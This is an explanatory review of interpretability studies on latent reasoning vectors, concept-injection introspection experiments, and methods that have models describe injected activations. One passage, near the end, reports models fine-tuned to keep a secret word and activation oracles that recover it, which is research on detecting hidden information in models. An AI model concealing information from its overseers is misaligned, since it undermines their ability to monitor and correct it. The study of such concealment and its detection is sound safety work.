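Researchers had decoded intermediate results from Coconut and CODI and taken them as evidence that these systems reason in their vectors. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, checked whether the same patterns appear without the proposed mechanism. They trained versions of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 separately for logic problems (ProsQA) and arithmetic (GSM8K), so apart from the untrained base models, none of the models are frozen. They compared six kinds:

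- **Coconut** feeds its hidden states back in as input.
- **CODI** also does this, but learns by compressing written reasoning into the vectors.
- **Pause-as-thought** has Coconut's format and training schedule, but its slots hold learned vectors that are the same for every problem.
- **Perturbed Coconut** follows a training schedule that the researchers disrupted in 30% of updates.
- **The base model** has no training on the task.
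- **The written-reasoning model** learned only from ordinary text solutions.

The researchers forced the last two to process latent slots as well. For arithmetic, they applied the logit lens to every slot and counted how often it revealed a correct intermediate result. The table gives this *hit rate* alongside accuracy with and without the vectors.

| Model | GPT-2: hit rate | Accuracy | Vectors removed | Llama 3.2: hit rate | Accuracy | Vectors removed |
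|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.4% | 1.4% | – | 30.7% | 7.7% | – |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | – | 27.4% | 53.3% | – |
| Pause-as-thought | 62.1% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 7.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% | 12.1% |
| Perturbed Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% | 39.1% | 9.0% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 24.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% | 23.5% |

The untrained Llama model had the same hit rate as CODI, though it solved only 7.7% of the problems. Perturbed Coconut was the most accurate of the Llama models with latent vectors, and its vectors were the least readable. Among the trained GPT-2 models, pause-as-thought had the highest hit rate and the lowest accuracy.

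The result was similar on the logic problems. Coconut's designers suggested that its vectors explore several paths through a graph at once and gradually settle on the right one. The probability of the right path rose with each vector in Coconut, but it rose just as clearly in pause-as-thought, which feeds nothing back.

Aswal and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and heads at the token just before the answer. On logic problems, the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI attended little to their vectors, while the base and written-reasoning models attended significantly to slots they had never trained on. On arithmetic problems, all the GPT-2 models attended considerably to the slots.

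The Llama results are stronger evidence against the attention test. With pause-as-thought, the model attended substantially to the vectors on logic problems, but removing them left accuracy at 99.8%. With Coconut and CODI, it attended little to the vectors on arithmetic, yet removing them lowered accuracy by about 21 points for each method. A model can therefore depend heavily on the vectors even when average attention to them from the answer position is low.

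When the researchers removed each model's vectors, only perturbed Coconut in GPT-2 lost accuracy on logic problems, falling from 96.0% to 91.8%. In arithmetic, removal raised this model's accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1% but hurt every other model.

**Patching.** Removal can't show whether a model was using the vectors while it had them, since it may have another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on one problem (the clean run) and on a partner problem with a different answer (the corrupted run). They copied hidden states from the clean run into the corrupted one, and measured how far the output moved back:

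$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ from those of the clean run. Recovery is 1 if the patch restores the clean output completely and 0 if it does nothing.

On logic problems, copying the states at the prompt positions in GPT-2 Coconut reduced the divergence from 15.3 to 1.6, a recovery of about 0.90. Copying the latent vectors recovered almost nothing, although patching only the attention blocks' output had a small effect. On arithmetic problems, copying all the latent vectors together gave the strongest recovery in Coconut, perturbed Coconut and CODI. Perturbed Coconut's vectors thus strongly influenced its answers, even though the model did better without them.

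A latent vector's influence may lie in only a few of its directions. To find them, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss at each latent vector for many problems and kept the directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' squared length. For GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, this took an average of 12 to 33 directions on logic problems and 36 to 142 on arithmetic. For Llama, it took only one or two on logic problems, but between 7 and 304 on arithmetic.

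Removing these directions from the GPT-2 vectors lowered arithmetic accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On logic problems, removal had no effect, but amplifying the directions up to 100-fold in Coconut and pause-as-thought changed more answers than amplifying random ones. Aswal and colleagues conclude that use is a matter of degree, but effects at that strength are weak evidence about vectors of normal size.

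Llama's one or two directions may also be an artefact of its high accuracy. A confident correct answer produces almost no gradient, and these models got at most two of the 500 test problems wrong, so a few examples could have determined the result.

### A case where the tests agree

Attention, decoding and intervention can also support the same conclusion. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. The dots are ordinary vocabulary tokens, so their embeddings are familiar to the model and contain nothing about the question. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no special training in using filler, often answered better with it. DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%.

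With 100 filler dots, the answer position in DeepSeek put about 18% of its attention on the dots in layer 40. Its attention to the question fell from 15.8% without filler to 3% or 4%. For questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the logit lens showed the first number at early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not.

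Brauer and colleagues then transplanted the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one problem to another. For questions with one fact, this moved the first problem's answer from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For questions with two facts, transplanting only the positions where a number was readable produced most of the effect, and transplanting the rest produced almost none. This links the readable content to the answer much more closely than a probe or an attention score could.

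### Combining the results

In the table below, a probe is positive when it beats its controls on held-out examples. The swap replaces the injected vectors with those from an input with a different correct answer.

| Probe on injected vector | Probe on later positions | Attention | Swap changes answers? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | High | Yes | The model uses the content, and attention may indicate the route |
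| Positive | Positive | Low | Yes | The model uses the content through a few heads, early layers or intermediate tokens |
| Positive | Positive | Either | No | The information travels, but the answer depends on something else, such as text that says the same |
| Positive | At chance | High | No | The slots may act as a sink or a general prompt |
| Positive | At chance | Low | No | The model probably does not pick up this property |
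| At chance | At chance | Either | No | The vectors may lack the property or be nearly identical |
| At chance | Either | Either | Yes | The probe missed the content, or the replacement was disruptive |

In the last row, if the new answers match the replacement, such as "blue" for a blue car, then the vector holds the colour in a form the probe could not detect. An unrelated answer, such as "seven", suggests disruption instead.

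## Attention to injected activations in studies of introspection

Some researchers test whether a model can report on its own internal state by injecting vectors into its residual stream while it processes a fixed text. They then ask the model whether anything changed, where the change was, or what it was about. If high attention to the altered positions meant that the model had read them, attention should help predict which reports are correct.

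### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this experiment, known as *concept injection*, in 2025 with the company's Claude models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran it on Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model's weights were frozen in the experiments described here. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the residual stream at layer 37 at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread".
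2. Subtract the average of the same measurement for 100 unrelated words. The result, $v$, is the concept's direction.
3. Tell the model that a researcher will inject a thought on half of the trials. On those trials, add the direction to the residual stream with strength $\alpha$, usually 4, so that $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v$.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

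Concept injection is a form of steering. Unlike a soft token, it adds no position to the input, so the slot effects described earlier do not arise. Because the concept enters partway through the network, only the later layers can respond to it.

The injection often also covers the position that produces the answer. In most of the experiments in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), it continued through every token the model generated. The injected concept can then affect the next word without the model attending to other positions.

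Correctly naming an injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, because adding a "bread" direction late in the network makes the word "bread" more likely. Detection is harder to explain this way, because the bread direction has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lederman and Mahowald therefore scored naming and detection separately, and sorted each claim of detection by whether the model named the right concept, a wrong one or none. Macar and colleagues report that models detect that something is unusual but often make up what it is.

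Accurate self-reports would be useful for safety because researchers could ask a model about its goals or uncertainty instead of reverse-engineering its internals. In concept injection, the text is identical with and without the injection, so the model can't get the right answer from the text. It might still say "yes" because the injection disturbs it in some general way, so it matters how often the model says "yes" without an injection and how it answers unrelated questions with one.

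### The same rise in attention for detected and undetected concepts

Gemma3-27B detected the injection in 38% of trials, averaged over 500 concepts, and never reported one when there was none. The detection rate ranged from 0% for 63 of the concepts, including silk, to 100% for garlic.

Macar and colleagues measured attention from the last token before the answer, averaged over heads in each layer, for the 20 concepts the model detected most often. As they increased the injection strength, attention to the injected positions rose and attention to the special token that opens the text fell. The shift lasted for several layers after the injection and gradually faded.

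The 20 least-detected concepts showed a similar trend, so a rise in average attention is not enough to produce detection and does not predict which concepts the model will report. The fall in attention to the opening token adds little evidence, because attention weights must sum to 1.

A few heads could still respond differently to detected concepts without this showing in the averages. To look for them, the researchers trained probes on the residual stream before and after each of the 50 heads that seemed most relevant. No head's output helped the probes distinguish detected concepts from undetected ones. Disabling whole attention layers one at a time also had little effect on detection. But replacing the output of layer 45's feed-forward block with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

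The researchers then broke the feed-forward blocks into smaller features with *transcoders*, separately trained networks that approximate what each block computes. They found two kinds of feature that matter for detection:

- **Evidence carriers** become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and some respond to particular concepts.
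- **Gates** push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them.

On this account, the model reports an injection when the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough. Resetting the top gates to the activity they have when nothing is injected reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Disabling the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, as the account predicts. Undetected concepts suppressed this gate less than detected ones did.

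The mechanism seems to depend on post-training. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Attention may still help carry the signal between positions. Macar and colleagues say that its role remains unclear, and that the attention layers contribute collectively even though no single head is critical. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that detected and undetected concepts differ mainly in how later feed-forward blocks process the injected vector.

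### Injected-minus-clean attention

Attention has a clearer role when the model must report where an injection took place, because information about the location has to reach the answer position. Zou, Sun and colleagues tested this kind of report in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), using frozen, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each prompt listed ten numbered words. The researchers added a concept's direction at one word or at none, and the model had to give the word's label or answer "none". They injected at layer 3 in Qwen and layer 0 in the other two, much earlier than in Gemma3-27B.

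Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the models named the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials, compared with 10% expected from choosing at random among the ten positions. These figures apply only to concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. Injecting random directions of the same length gave 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, so a large disturbance alone was not enough for the models to identify the position reliably.

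To see where the models got the location from, Zou and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the injection and subtracted the attention weights. If $a_t$ is the clean weight on token $t$ and $\Delta s_t$ is the change in its score, the weight in the injected run is

$$a_t^{\text{inj}}=\frac{a_t\,e^{\Delta s_t}}{\sum_u a_u\,e^{\Delta s_u}}$$

In an invented example, the injection raises one token's score by 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged:

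| Tokens | Clean weight | Injected weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 60.0% | 56.4% | −3.6 points |
| Token with the higher score | 1.0% | 6.9% | +5.9 points |
| All other text | 39.0% | 36.7% | −2.3 points |

The first token looks the most important by raw attention mass, as is often the case with attention sinks. Taking the difference between the two runs removes what they share and identifies the one token whose score changed.

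The difference still depends on the starting weight. If the same token had started at 0.01%, its weight would have risen by only 0.06 percentage points. The measure also requires a clean run with the same tokens in the same places. This is easy for concept injection, but a soft token has no natural clean version, so the difference would depend on which replacement is used, as in the swap tests.

A positive difference does not show that the model uses what it attends to, either. Macar and colleagues also compared injected runs with uninjected ones, and they found that attention rose even for concepts the model never reported.

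### Router heads and gate heads

Zou and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its value from the clean run. Most replacements had almost no effect, but replacing one or two heads in a single layer of each model clearly affected whether the model named the right position. They call these *router heads*.

The injection increased the router heads' attention to the token immediately after the altered word, rather than to the altered word. Earlier layers had presumably copied a trace of the injection to that next token. Measuring attention only at the injected positions would have missed the increase.

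The researchers then forced the router heads to put all their attention on the token after a different candidate word, without moving the injection. The table gives averages over the six labelling schemes. The remaining answers named other positions.

| Model | Router heads | Names the redirected position | Names the injected position | Answers "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 24, heads 29 and 31 | 63.2% | 1.6% | 32.9% |
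| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 70.0% | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Layer 29, heads 1 and 11 | 36.0% | 27.6% | 30.8% |

Attention in these heads therefore directly influences the answer, most clearly in Qwen and LLaMA. But nothing was injected at the position to which attention was redirected, so the heads were probably picking up which candidate it was rather than the injected concept. Forcing attention to that position produced a confident but false report.

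A separate set of 32 heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports any position. Zou and colleagues call these *gate heads*, which are different from the gate features in Gemma3-27B. Replacing their outputs in an injected run with those from a clean run raised the rate of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in LLaMA and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The rate stayed high even when the router heads still had their outputs from an injected run, so the location could be available without the model reporting it.

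The gate heads also allow a direct comparison between attention weights and the values they multiply. An injection changes both, and the change in a head's output splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta o=W_O(\Delta V)^{\top}a^{\text{inj}}+W_O(V^{\text{clean}})^{\top}\Delta a$$

Here $a$ is the vector of attention weights, $V$ holds the value vectors and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The first part comes from the changed values and the second from the changed weights acting on the clean values. Removing each part from the gate heads had the following effect on how often the models named the right position, with ordered digits as labels:

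| Model | Nothing removed | Changed weights removed | Changed values removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 38.8% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 74.1% | 13.9% |

In all three models, the changed values affected the answer far more than the changed weights did. The comparison somewhat favours the values, because they are multiplied by the injected run's weights, so any joint effect is counted towards the values. Even so, a researcher who looked only at the attention of these heads would have missed most of what affected the answer.

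Attention in the gate heads did differ between concepts. For concepts the models located well, the injection raised the score of the token after the altered word 1.8 to 5.3 times as much as for concepts they located poorly. The keys changed only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much, so the larger increase came mainly from how well the change in the keys matched the heads' queries.

This is compatible with the result from Gemma3-27B, because Macar and colleagues averaged over all heads in a yes-or-no task, while Zou and colleagues examined selected heads in a task that requires a location. Attention to injected vectors can be informative in a few heads identified by intervention even when the average over all heads is uninformative.

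### Traces that the model does not report

A model may carry the location of an injection to its answer position and still give the wrong answer. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a linear probe could recover with what OLMo 3 32B reported. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, added one vector to every word of one sentence, and asked the model which sentence was altered. The probe predicted which sentence was altered from the residual stream at the final position, where the model gives its answer. They repeated this on checkpoints from different points in pretraining, with the weights frozen each time.

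| Version of the model | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. The location was therefore easy to decode at the early model's answer position, but the model answered no better than chance. The released model reported the location accurately when the injection was at layer 0 and much less accurately when it was at layer 6, so one poor score does not show that a model is generally unable to locate injections.

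Even untrained networks carried some of this information. At the start of pretraining, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. In another test, on randomly initialized networks, the researchers left out the instructions and the question and injected a vector eight times the usual length. After 256 more tokens of neutral text, a probe still identified the sentence 21.5% of the time. Blocking all attention from the injected sentence to later positions eliminated the trace.

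Attention can therefore spread such a trace through a network that has not learned to detect injections. As with other probes, success here does not show that the model based its answers on the information the probe found.

The released OLMo model could also locate random vectors. With the injection at layer 6, it located 32.6% of them, compared with 42.8% of concept vectors. The models that Zou and colleagues tested almost never located random vectors, but they could answer "none", whereas Rubin and colleagues always took the most probable of the nine sentence numbers as the answer. A weak signal can make the right number more probable than the other numbers but still less probable than "none". The two studies also injected into different amounts of text, which could explain part of the difference in results.

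Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between internal signals and reports in a frozen Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. Its effects then remained only in the stored keys and values from that exchange, so the model could access them only through attention.

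With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The logit lens showed the probability of "yes" rising substantially around layers 58 to 62, then falling sharply in the last two or three layers. A researcher who looked only at the answers to the plain question would have missed this signal.

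The injection shifted answers to obvious factual questions by less than 0.2 points, so it did not simply make the model say "yes" to everything. But it shifted answers to some misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Asking the model to choose the concept from a list of nine gives stronger evidence, since a general disturbance would not favour the right one. When the prompt included the document, the model's choices carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept.

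The effect of the document does not generalize to every model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Asking a model to describe an injected vector

Researchers also inject vectors so that a model can describe what they represent. They usually take an activation from one run, insert it into a separate prompt, and ask the model what it means. The description could be wrong about the activation's source if it comes from the prompt around the vector, or if it only restates the text that produced the activation without revealing how the model in the first run processed that text.

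*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) converts a hidden state into several soft tokens, which a frozen model with a trained LoRA describes in words. By design, the model always gets the same instruction and never sees a question about the original text, so the prompt can't suggest a different description for each activation.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions of activations convey information beyond the original text. They used Patchscopes, which inserts one activation into a model and requires no extra training when the model describes its own activations, and LIT, which fine-tunes the describing model and gives it the activations of every token. The task was to answer factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same type of model the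 original text and the question but no activations.

| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only model on average. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations and had an ordinary Llama answer questions from the reconstruction. This approach did at least as well as LIT on four of six question types.

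These results show that the describing model could have answered by recovering the original text from the injected activations and using its own knowledge. They do not show that it ignored the activations, which were its only access to that text. When Li and colleagues gave the two models different knowledge, the describing model often answered from its own, even when the first model did not know the answer.

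Researchers can rule out clues in the text by using activations from text unrelated to the answer. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used LoRA to train copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word, such as "moon", secret. They took activations while the models wrote controlled, uninformative text and gave them to an *activation oracle*, another LoRA-trained copy that answers questions about activations. The oracle often recovered the secret word from the models trained to give hints, although it could not have inferred the word from the text.

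The same experiments show that an oracle can contain a concept without naming it. For the models trained only on the secret-word task with hints, an oracle trained on an ordinary Qwen's activations named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time, although a probe could still find the word inside those oracles. An oracle's failure to name a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles also invent details, give vague answers, and are hard to evaluate because they may be recovering text from the activations.

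**Soft prompts.** A trained soft prompt has no source text to recover, but researchers can train it to imitate a known instruction and compare the model's description with that instruction. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) did this with four vectors and a frozen Gemma 3 4B. When the vectors came before the user's message, they reproduced 97% of the effect of "Be concise", measured by how closely the model's predictions matched. But when asked what the vectors meant, the model gave muddled answers such as "Rewrite".

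They then trained the vectors inside short phrases such as "Be ___" and "Please ___". The effect was about the same, at 99%, but the model now described the instruction as "Be concise". It described vectors trained this way to produce Spanish as "Please respond in Spanish". The phrases contain neither "concise" nor "Spanish", so these details must have come from the vectors. The training method affected how well the model described the vectors, even though it barely changed their effect on the model's behaviour.

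The Spanish example also shows that a soft prompt can affect a description without the model identifying the prompt. With the vectors placed before the message, the model described them in Spanish but didn't say that they were an instruction to use Spanish. A reader could guess the instruction from the language of the answer, and in principle so could the model once it had written a few words. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the first token of the answer.

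The evidence is weaker when there is no known instruction. The same project trained a soft prompt to imitate a steering vector that makes the model write dramatic literary prose. The model described the soft prompt as an instruction to emulate J.G. Ballard, but also to speak for "Iaeb Jagthos", a character it had apparently invented. A shorter account of the project, *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), calls the descriptions accurate yet diverse, but there was no correct text to check them against.

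*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) offers a way to test a model's descriptions of an injected vector. The researchers trained the embedding of a new word to change how Gemma answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They asked Gemma about the word, then asked nearly identical questions without it to see what Gemma would have said anyway. Another model condensed the answers into a written instruction, which the researchers gave to Gemma in place of the trained word. If the instruction produces the same behaviour, the description has captured at least part of what the vector does.
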